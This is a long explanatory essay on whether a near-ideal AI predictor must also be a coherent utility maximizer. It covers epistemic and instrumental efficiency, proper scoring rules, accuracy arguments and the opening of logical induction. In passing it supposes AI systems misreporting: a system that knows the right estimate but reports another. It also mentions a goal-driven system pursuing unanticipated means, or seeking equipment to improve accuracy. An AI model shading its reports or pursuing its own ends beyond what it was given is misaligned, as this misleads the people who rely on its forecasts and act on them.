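# Whether a near-ideal AI predictor must also be a coherent utility maximizer

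## The two idealizations and the forecaster's question

An idealization is a simplified model of a perfect reasoner or chooser that people use to predict what a real system will do. In the study of advanced AI, it helps mostly when the system is more capable than the person making the prediction, because that person cannot retrace the system's reasoning. Two idealizations are common. One treats the system as an ideal predictor, meaning that nobody can tell in advance which way its forecasts will be wrong. The other treats it as an ideal chooser, meaning that it has stable goals and picks the option that serves them best.

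Suppose a forecaster at an electricity company has to predict how a very capable AI system will behave once the company installs it. The system will estimate demand, and later it may also decide which power stations run. If she models it as an ideal predictor, she should expect demand estimates that she cannot improve on, but she cannot infer from this how it would run the power stations. If she models it as an ideal chooser, she needs to know its goals, and she should expect it to use any means of achieving them that she can think of, including ones the company never considered. The two forecasts call for different precautions, so she needs to know whether a system can be a near-ideal predictor without also being a near-ideal chooser.

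### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that measures how far a chooser prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If her utilities were instead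 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry with free hands, leaving it would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she would leave it.

Her credence in rain and her ranking of the three outcomes are the same both times. Knowing exactly what she believes about the weather is not enough to predict whether she will take the umbrella.

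The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, divides the theory into three parts: a utility function, a probability function and the rule that combines them. An ideal predictor supplies only the probability function. By the entry's definition, a utility function and a probability function *represent* a chooser's preferences if the chooser prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The definition doesn't require the chooser to calculate expected utility. Some decision theorists hold that utility is a real psychological quantity, others that it is only a convenient way to summarize preferences, and a forecaster can work with either view.

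Instrumental coherence is the corresponding property of a system's behaviour. A system has it if its choices, across situations and over time, fit one set of beliefs and one stable set of preferences over states of the world.

### Efficiency is relative to an observer and a domain

The usual definition of an ideal predictor comes from *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A system is *epistemically efficient* relative to an observer, in a domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence need not know the number, but people should not expect its guess to be 10% too high, because the system could use any reasoning that led them to expect this error to correct its guess.

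The definition doesn't limit the size of the errors. A system that gives every toss of a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads is efficient relative to almost everybody, but it is useless to a gambler. Whether a system is efficient depends heavily on what the observer knows. The electricity company's system may be efficient relative to the forecaster but not relative to an engineer who knows that a large factory is about to close.

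A reader commenting below the Arbital entry offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient. The proof assumes that an AI never knowingly keeps a bias, and that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. It could then predict any error that people could, and would already have removed it. The reader concluded that superintelligences are efficient "at all tasks", but the argument covers only tasks whose output is an estimate. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about bias, which fits a system's credences better than its reports, because a system with some reason to shade its answers could know the right number and report another.

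*Instrumental efficiency* is the counterpart for action. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot find a strategy that serves the system's goals better than the one it picks. Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone predicts that it will follow strategy X, and a listener thinks of a strategy Y that seems to yield more paperclips, then either the machine will not follow X, or Y has a flaw the listener missed, or X is better than the listener thinks. Chess programs are a milder example. An ordinary player should explain a strong program's moves only by its chance of winning, never by a preference for pawn moves, and should take a surprising move as a sign of having misjudged the position. When Yudkowsky wrote, an international grandmaster with hours to think could reasonably suspect that a program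 had made a real mistake. Fewer players can do so now that engines are stronger, but whether an engine counts as efficient still depends on the observer.

Instrumental efficiency and instrumental coherence are easy to confuse, but a system can have either one without the other. A system is efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't think of a better strategy than the one it uses, and coherent if its choices are consistent with one another. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's choices can be entirely coherent, since one goal and one set of beliefs explain them all, but anybody with a correct map can think of a better strategy than delivering the pizza to the highway. Conversely, a chess program can find better moves than any a novice can think of, while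 its preferences among unclear positions shift from game to game in a way that no single valuation would fit and that the novice will never notice.

Another difficulty with the instrumental notions is that they presuppose ends. Another reader of Yudkowsky's entry tried applying the definition to Google Maps and could not think of a reasonable account of the program's goals. Even when a system does appear to have ends, its behaviour alone does not reveal them. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a model of the world.

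### A market has accurate prices and no plans

Yudkowsky's main example of epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded stock. He thinks anyone who claims to have a repeatable way to predict 10% price moves over one month in the large American companies in the S&P 500 is mistaken. Prices do turn out to be wrong, sometimes badly, but people cannot reliably predict the direction of the error, because a trader who could would buy or sell until the error was gone.

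The record of professional investors fits this. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of actively managed large-company American funds did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, after 79% in 2025. A majority of such funds beat the index in only three of 25 years, according to the Indexology Blog's *Measuring the Managers* (2026). Fees explain part of the shortfall but apparently not all of it, since 67% of institutional large-company accounts trailed the index in 2025 before fees, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*. These are indirect tests, because a fund can trail an index for reasons other than the accuracy of prices. The results also vary by market. Ganti and colleagues report that only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their benchmark in the first half of 2026. Six months is a short record,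 but the difference is a reason not to assume that a finding about one market holds in another.

Relative to nearly everyone, the prices of large American shares come close to what an ideal predictor would give, but markets offer nothing comparable for strategy. Prices do not select among options, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get back a design for a thorium reactor that no human proposal could beat. He adds that a company's share price often jumps when the company dismisses a bad chief executive or corrects some other mistake. Many traders had known about the mistake for years, but it persisted because they had no way to profit from correcting it.

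A market also lacks the kind of preferences that instrumental coherence requires. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, recounts his disagreement on this point with Wentworth, an alignment researcher. In Wentworth's example of a market with two traders, Alice gives twice as much weight to a proportional change in her peppers as to one in her mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. The market price is three peppers for one mushroom. An outsider then offers the market a large quantity of peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Whether the market accepts depends on which trader is rich, and the price does not show that.

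The dialogue's figures mistakenly give each trader the holdings that suit the other, but the example still works once this is corrected. At a price of three to one, Alice will hold six peppers per mushroom and Bob one and a half. Suppose one of them owns 20,000 mushrooms, the other owns almost nothing, and the offer is 60,000 peppers. If Alice is the rich one, she gains by accepting, but if Bob is, he would lose by accepting and so refuses. The two markets have the same prices but make opposite choices, so no single set of preferences over peppers and mushrooms describes both.

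Soares granted this, but answered that the claim was only that sufficiently good optimizers are epistemically efficient, not that every epistemically efficient system is an optimizer. Later in the dialogue he was less sure. He suggested that a market might have preferences over who gets what, and that competent traders would find side payments that let them collect every sure gain, so the market as a whole would start to look coherent. Wentworth conceded some of this for ideal traders, but maintained that with actual traders, systems that nobody can drain of money are common and systems that never pass up a sure gain are rare. Even on Soares's account, though, the coherence would come from the traders' skill at making deals with each other, not from more accurate prices.

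### How much efficiency an argument needs

The most direct criticism of these definitions comes from a commenter on Yudkowsky's entry, who had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. The commenter argued that being efficient relative to humanity roughly means being smarter in every way, while the systems people worry about are smarter in only some ways. Neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seems to change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. The commenter thought that assuming efficiency even makes the safety problem easier.

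Yudkowsky conceded in his reply that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. He defended it as very plausible given enough cognitive power, and as a compact answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will do something a human can already see is foolish. He also used it to distinguish superintelligences from corporations, which make obvious mistakes all the time. And an AI that is efficient in no domain could not even play superhuman chess. His Arbital entry *Advanced agent properties* is consistent with the concession. He writes there that efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient but not necessary for an AI to be able to use any tactic a human can think of.

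The commenter seems right about the global version. A forecaster rarely needs to know whether a system beats all of humanity at everything, and almost no system will. She can use the local version and check whether she, or the experts available to her, can predict a particular system's errors on a particular kind of question.

### Three kinds of system

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes a standard agent as a loop in which the agent observes, builds a model of the world, forecasts the effects of possible actions, uses its utility function to choose an action, and acts. Real systems perform different parts of that loop.

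- A *pretrained predictor* is a model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text or other data, as a base language model does.
- A *tool-like system* answers queries and leaves the choice of action to a person or to separate code.
- A *reinforcement-learned agent* is a system whose training rewarded the results of its actions.

A product can belong to more than one of these. Developers make chat assistants by training a pretrained predictor further, now often with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks. A customer may then use the assistant purely as a tool.

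### What would count as coming apart

The claim that prediction and coherent choice "come apart" has three senses, and people who disagree about it are sometimes defending different ones.

Epistemic efficiency and instrumental coherence are logically separable if we can consistently describe a system that has the first without the second, even if nobody could build it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept at least half of the case for separability in "More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that good predictors converge because there is one reality to predict and essentially one good way to score predictions of it, whereas "steering" has a free parameter, the destination. For example, two generals on opposite sides can be equally skilled. But every system may still need some destination, and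 logical separability requires a possible system that has none.

In the theory of active inference, which Levine sets beside utility maximization, an agent has two probability distributions over observations. One describes what the agent expects to observe. The other, which the theorist adds, represents its goal, and the agent acts to make the observations that are likely under this distribution come true. For example, a creature whose goal distribution is centered on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold "surprising" and puts on a coat. Accuracy constrains only the creature's expectations, so this is not a case of a predictor becoming an agent by predicting alone.

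For systems that someone could build, the question is whether a method with finite data and computation could produce a highly accurate predictor without also producing a planner with goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares say it could not, because good prediction itself requires planning. They argue that a system that has to discover new physics must design experiments, change course when it notices halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and even be strategic about the order of its thoughts. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that lacks this ability: it only outputs probabilities and cannot manage its own reasoning well enough to be useful. By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes "Scientist AI", a design for systems that understand the world rather than pursue goals in it. The answer depends on whether the planning that good prediction requires stays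 confined to the question at hand or grows into stable preferences about the outside world.

For existing systems, this is a question of measurement. A system is efficient without being coherent if a specified observer cannot predict its errors in a specified domain and its choices there fit no single stable set of preferences. But any system looks efficient to a weak enough observer, and a system that has never been offered a choice gives no evidence about whether it is coherent. A clear case would show that efficiency without coherence is possible in principle, but only at that system's level of accuracy, because the argument from magnets and experiments concerns predictors much better than any people have been able to test so far.

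## What accuracy alone requires of a predictor

A system that has never faced a choice can still make good or bad forecasts. Philosophers who work on *epistemic utility theory* ask what credences must be like if only closeness to the truth counts in their favour. By that standard, credences must obey the laws of probability and change in one particular way when evidence arrives. Neither result refers to money or actions. But the proofs rely heavily on decision theory, so it is reasonable to suspect that they assume a preference. If they do, a good predictor would be a kind of utility maximizer after all.

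### Scoring a forecast

The meteorologist George Brier proposed his score in 1950 to judge weather forecasts such as a 30% chance of rain. It gives a forecaster with credence p in an event a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and the penalties for separate propositions add up. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is certain of something false, in which case the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

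Both scores are *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster expects to minimize the penalty only by reporting its actual credence. Suppose its credence is q and it reports p. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecaster's report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest only when p = q. The same is true of the expected penalty under the logarithmic score.

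Some natural-looking penalties reward a forecaster for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the report and the truth, so that a report of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.3 then expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.3, but only 0.30 if it reports 0.

When exactly one outcome on a list can occur, a common version of the logarithmic score counts only the credence in the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who gave every outcome a credence of 1 would receive no penalty, so this version is strictly proper only among forecasts whose credences already sum to 1.

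### Why incoherent credences lose

Credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the laws of probability, so coherent credences in rain and in no rain must sum to 1. Suppose a system gives 0.6 to each. Exactly one of the two will be true, so its Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The second pair *dominates* the first, meaning that it has a lower penalty in every possible state of the world.

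Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage used this fact in a game for misers, which Joyce (1998) describes in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. A miser receives a dollar for naming some credences and later pays back a penalty based on the Brier score. If she names 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation, she pays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Naming 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved her a penny either way. De Finetti also argued that incoherent odds expose a bettor to a sure loss (a Dutch book), and according to *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence*, he showed that both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. Joyce thought such arguments show only what is prudent for somebody who wants money. He dropped the miser and treated the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy. On his account, incoherent credences are flawed because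 they are further from the truth than they need to be.

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, gave a self-contained proof for strictly proper scores in general. The theorem now has a stronger form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out. Take a finite set of propositions, closed under "not", "and" and "or", and a penalty that is strictly proper and continuous, so that small changes in credence make only small changes in the penalty. Then

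- for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible state of the world;
- for a coherent set, no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some.

Predd and colleagues also assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate propositions. According to *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Richard Pettigrew announced a proof without that assumption, but it had flaws, and Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss then found correct proofs.

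The theorem has a simple geometric explanation for the Brier score. On a graph with credence in rain on the horizontal axis and credence in no rain on the vertical axis, the two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the line segment between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the system's credences to whichever corner turns out to be true. From (0.6, 0.6), the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is the squared distance to the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the corner, 0.50. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore lowers the penalty by 0.02 whether or not it rains.

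With more propositions, the line becomes a many-sided solid whose corners are the possible combinations of truth values, and the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of those corners. For any point outside the solid, the nearest point in the solid is closer to every corner than the outside point is. For other strictly proper scores, a quantity called Bregman divergence replaces squared distance. The journal version, *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2009), explains this connection.

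The other half of the theorem follows from strict propriety. A forecaster with coherent credences expects any other credences to score worse than its own. Any alternative must therefore score worse in at least one state of the world, because otherwise it could not score worse on average.

Incoherent credences can also make a system epistemically inefficient. If its credences in two events add up to 1.2 and exactly one of the events will happen, an observer can tell that the total is 0.2 too high. The direction of an error is then predictable, so the system is not efficient relative to that observer. The loss of accuracy can be very small, though. When credences in a proposition and its negation sum to s, adjusting both equally so that they sum to 1 lowers the Brier penalty by (s − 1)²/2. That is 0.02 for the pair 0.6 and 0.6 but only 0.0002 for 0.51 and 0.51. A good accuracy record therefore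 rules out large inconsistencies between forecasts on the scored questions, but small ones could easily remain.

Coherence is also much weaker than accuracy. A system that gives rain a credence of 0.99 every day in a desert is coherent, and the theorem doesn't determine which coherent credences to adopt. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised the case of a trick coin known to have a 0.7 chance of heads. A system gives heads a credence of 0.7 and tails 0.6. Under the Brier score, every pair that dominates this one gives heads something other than 0.7, so dominance alone seems to favor abandoning the one credence that the evidence supports. Changing only the tails credence, to 0.3, restores coherence but does not dominate the original pair, because the penalty if the coin lands tails is 0.98 rather than 0.65. But given the known chance, the expected penalty falls from 0.51 to 0.42. The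 case shows that dominance is not a complete guide to improving a forecast, but it gives no reason to prefer the incoherent pair.

Comparing two systems by accuracy also makes sense only if both have to answer the same questions. The Stanford entry points out that a system with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain could halve its total Brier penalty by having no opinion about one of them. Using the average penalty instead doesn't help, because a system could then get a perfect score by being certain of one tautology and having no other opinions.

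### Updating on evidence

Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. After learning E and nothing more, the new credence in X should be the old credence in X and E together, divided by the old credence in E:

$$C_{\text{new}}(X) = \frac{C(X \,\&\, E)}{C(E)}$$

Suppose the electricity company's system assigns a probability of 0.3 to a cold day with record demand, 0.1 to a cold day without it, and 0.6 to a day that isn't cold. If it learns that the day will be cold, its probability for record demand should become 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

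Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, derived this rule from accuracy. They considered *updating plans*, which assign new credences to each piece of evidence that might arrive, and proved that the plan with the best expected accuracy is the one that conditionalizes. This again follows from strict propriety. If the system plans to respond to cold with a credence of r in record demand, cold days contribute 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.1r² to its expected Brier penalty. This contribution is 0.084 at r = 0.6 and reaches its minimum, 0.075, at r = 0.75, the credence given by conditionalizing. The same reasoning applies separately to every other possible piece of evidence.

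Greaves and Wallace judge an updating rule using the credences that the system had before it learned anything, so a system with foolish starting credences will expect its foolish updates to be best. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, instead judge the starting credences and the updating plan together, by adding their penalties. If the plan isn't to conditionalize, some other combination of starting credences and plan has a lower total penalty in every state of the world.

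Suppose a system has a credence of 0.4 in rain and plans to have a credence of 0.6 an hour later, although it will learn nothing in between. If it rains, the two penalties are 0.36 and 0.16, and if it doesn't, they are 0.16 and 0.36, so the total is 0.52 either way. With a credence of 0.5 at both times, the total would be 0.50. The numbers are the same as for the incoherent credences in rain and no rain, because planning to change a credence without new evidence is the same kind of inconsistency spread over time.

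Both arguments assume that evidence is a true proposition, learned with certainty, from a list of alternatives known in advance. Real data often violate these assumptions, as when a faulty sensor reports cold on a mild day. The Stanford entry describes Miriam Schoenfield's result that, in such cases, the best plan is to conditionalize on the fact that the evidence arrived. In this example, that means conditionalizing on the sensor having reported cold, not on the day being cold. Both arguments also concern plans, so they show what a system loses by planning badly but not whether it will carry out its plan.

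### Which measures of accuracy count

The dominance argument for coherence depends on measuring accuracy with a strictly proper score, and philosophers disagree about what justifies that choice. If the penalty is instead the plain distance of each credence from the truth, credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation receive a total penalty of 1 whether the proposition is true or false, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of credences in a proposition and its negation dominates any other, because each pair's penalties in the two possible states add up to 2. Someone who preferred this measure would have no dominance argument for coherence here.

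Joyce derived his measures from a list of axioms about closeness to the truth. He later offered a different argument, reported in the Stanford entry, which starts from the premise that any coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence. A measure that is not strictly proper would let somebody with those credences regard another set as at least as good and switch to it without new evidence, so the original set would not be the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. To a reader who does not already accept the premise, the argument may seem to assume much of what it is meant to prove.

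Other critics think these measures leave out something valuable. Graham Oddie imagines two people guessing how many stars are on the flag of Suriname, which has one. The first is certain there are two, and the second divides her credence equally between two and three. Oddie thinks the first is closer to the truth, but the Brier score penalizes the first more (2 against 1.5). An electricity company would have a similar complaint about a score that treated small errors in forecasting demand as no better than large ones. Ben Levinstein points out that a question's importance can depend on how things turn out, and has shown that a score with penalties weighted accordingly is no longer strictly proper. In *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning* (2019), Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler question whether numbers can represent epistemic value. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*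 (2024), Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson doubt that accuracy is the only epistemic value.

A forecaster needs to know which score the developers used to train or select the system and whether it is strictly proper, but can leave the question of what makes a belief valuable to philosophers. Two strictly proper scores can still rank the same systems differently. Suppose ten events all happen. System A gave nine of them a credence of 1 and the other 0.001, while system B gave each 0.6. The Brier score favours A, with a total penalty of about 1.0 against 1.6 for B, but the logarithmic score favours B, with about 5.1 against 6.9 for A. The argument against incoherence holds with either score.

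### Whether epistemic utility is a utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments in this field combine a measure of epistemic utility with a norm from decision theory. The norm is applied to possible credences instead of possible acts, and epistemic utility replaces ordinary utility. The argument for coherence uses a slightly weakened rule against choosing a dominated option. Greaves and Wallace's result depends on the stronger rule of maximizing expected utility. When Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow replaced that rule with one that allows for risk aversion, and adjusted the measure of accuracy to match, they found that a different way of updating was best.

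Taken literally, then, these arguments describe an agent whose one goal is accuracy. Joyce's wording encourages this reading, since he holds that a rational believer "must strive" for accurate beliefs. A system that actually chose its credences to raise its expected accuracy would be an expected-utility maximizer with an unusual utility function.

Hilary Greaves devised a case in 2013 that shows what such a chooser would do. In the version in Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017), Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play.

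If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives a total Brier penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, that mistake adds a penalty of 1, but all ten children will certainly come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total is 1. In general, her expected penalty is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. So a chooser who wants only accuracy should be certain that the child she plainly sees is not there.

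Changing the score doesn't remove the problem. The logarithmic score gives Emily an infinite penalty if x is 0, but lowering x to 0.1 still reduces her expected penalty from about 6.9 to about 4.3. Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a similar bribe for any measure of accuracy.

Michael Caie described a related case, also in 2013, in which a statement's truth depends by definition on the believer's credence, so no mind reader is needed. The statement is true exactly when the believer's credence in it is below 0.5. A coherent believer's lowest possible Brier penalty for the statement and its negation is 0.50, at credences of 0.5 and 0.5. But a believer who gives 0.5 to the statement and 1 to its negation makes the statement false and receives a penalty of only 0.25. This incoherent believer is more accurate than any coherent one could be. The dominance theorem still holds, because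 for each fixed state of the world some coherent pair of credences would have been more accurate, but adopting that pair would change the state.

### A standard for beliefs or an end to bring about

Konek and Levinstein reply that accuracy can be used to judge either a state of belief or the act of getting into it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down butter when he bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs resemble the record in that they are good if they fit the world as it is, however it came to be that way.

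The difference shows up in the calculation. Let I(p, w) be the inaccuracy of credences p in state of the world w, and let c be the forecaster's present credences. The expected inaccuracy of p, considered as a state of belief, is normally

$$\sum_w c(w)\, I(p,w)$$

and the expected inaccuracy of the act of adopting p is

$$\sum_w c(w \,\|\, p)\, I(p,w)$$

where c(w‖p) is the credence that w would be the actual state if the forecaster adopted p. Only the second formula gives credit for changing the world.

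Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She denies that there is a child in front of her and is certain that the other ten will come out, so her penalty is 1. If she were certain of all eleven children, her penalty would be 0 in the world as it now stands. She can tell this from her evidence, so her beliefs are defective by the standard of accuracy. But if she tried to adopt the better beliefs, each of the ten children would have only a 50% chance of appearing, and her expected penalty would rise to 5. Konek and Levinstein conclude that taking the bribe is a good *act* for somebody who cares about accuracy, but that the resulting *beliefs* are irrational.

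They add that an agent whose goal is accuracy would have no reason to only adjust its beliefs. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary might also improve its accuracy, and it should judge them the same way as the bribe. The Stanford entry reports that, under a strictly proper measure, an investigation that takes no effort or resources and might change one's credences always has a higher expected epistemic utility than not investigating. An agent that pursued accuracy would therefore seek out experiments, and perhaps the equipment to run them.

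Philosophers do not agree on this reply. Joyce and Pettigrew treat the choice of credences much more like an ordinary choice. They restrict the dominance rule to cases where credences don't affect what is true, and accept that incoherent credences can be right in other cases. Caie and Selim Berker would give up the argument from accuracy to coherence. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, concludes from these cases that the accuracy arguments never used the ordinary notions of dominance and expected utility. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, think that the field has conflated two projects, and that strict propriety cannot be a norm of epistemic decision theory as they understand it.

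Konek and Levinstein's view also has the uncomfortable consequence that no credence is rational in cases like Caie's. If the believer's credence in the statement is below 0.5, the statement is true and the credence should have been 1. If it is 0.5 or more, the statement is false and the credence should have been 0. Konek and Levinstein accept that the requirements of rationality are sometimes impossible to satisfy.

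Whether a predictor needs preferences is an easier question than what rationality demands of Emily. The theorems about coherence and updating compare penalties, and the comparisons hold whether or not the system wants a low penalty. A developer can score the systems and keep the one that scores best, just as a teacher can mark a spelling test for pupils who don't care about spelling. Judging a system by its accuracy therefore doesn't presuppose that it has a goal, though any particular system may still have one.

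An accuracy record may not show whether a system merely meets the standard of accuracy or pursues accuracy as an end. When credences have no effect on what happens, c(w‖p) equals c(w) and the two formulas give the same answer. Both kinds of system could then produce identical forecasts of, say, tomorrow's temperature. Their forecasts would differ only where a forecast can influence the outcome, as when a published warning of high demand leads customers to use less.

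### What the forecaster may infer

Suppose the electricity company's system has a long record of near-minimal penalties under a strictly proper score, on questions that it didn't choose and whose answers its forecasts didn't affect. The forecaster can reasonably expect its credences on similar questions to be nearly coherent, and expect it to revise them roughly by conditionalization when ordinary data arrive. She should expect both to hold less well where the logical relations between questions are hard to work out, because under the theorem a credence below 1 in any logical truth is incoherent, even if nobody has yet found the proof.

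A predictor's record of forecasts is no evidence of how it would run power stations, just as a walker's credence in rain does not settle whether she will take her umbrella. An accuracy score depends only on the credences and on what turned out to be true. If two systems have the same credence in record demand every morning, they get the same score, however many mornings are scored. This holds even if one system would start a reserve station at a credence of 0.05 and the other only at 0.5.

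## What to expect of a predictor with limited computation

No real system can have fully coherent credences, because the laws of probability require certainty in every logical truth at once. Suppose the electricity company's system is given the costs and limits of two hundred power stations and has to judge whether any schedule would meet a given demand for less than a million dollars. The data determine the answer, but there are too many schedules to check in time. A credence of 0.7 that a cheap enough schedule exists seems sensible, but it is incoherent, since the only coherent credence is 1 if there is such a schedule and 0 if there isn't.

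*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to illustrate the problem. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must be at least as confident in a statement as in anything that implies it, so it would then have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Conditionalization doesn't help, because it is a rule for learning from observations, and finding the digit requires calculation rather than new observations.

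The argument from Dutch books has the same weakness. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the bettor doesn't can guarantee a profit, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe. Eells and Ian Hacking both called for a weaker standard, hoping that a roughly unexploitable reasoner would also reason roughly well.

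### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction makes that weaker standard precise by treating credences as prices in a market. A separate *deductive process* proves statements over time. Dₙ is the finite list of statements it has proved by day n, and statements are never removed from the list. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

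On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every statement φ. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.

A *trader* is a sequence of daily strategies for buying and selling shares at these prices. One simple strategy is to buy whichever of φ and "not not-φ" is cheaper and sell the other. The traders that matter are *efficiently computable*, meaning that the time needed to write down the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

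A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains at limited risk. To define this, Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in every "world" W, meaning every assignment of true and false to statements that fits Dₙ and the elementary rules for "not", "and" and "or". If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, the possible values are

$$\left\{ W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) : n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

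A trader exploits the market if the possible net values of its trades never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If a proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for five dollars altogether. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least ten dollars, even if it never proves which one.

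A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A *logical inductor* is a market that satisfies the criterion.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Constructing one is difficult because the algorithm must set today's prices so that traders who react to those same prices cannot profit from them.

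With a single trader, the solution is to look for prices that the trader's own orders would not move. Let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares in φ that the trader would buy at prices V, with sales counted as negative. The algorithm considers the adjustment

$$\text{fix}(V)(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T(V)[\varphi])\big)$$

which raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, within the limits of 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what already costs a dollar and sells only what already costs nothing, so it cannot make a profit in any world. For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − p shares at price p is content at a price of 0.6.

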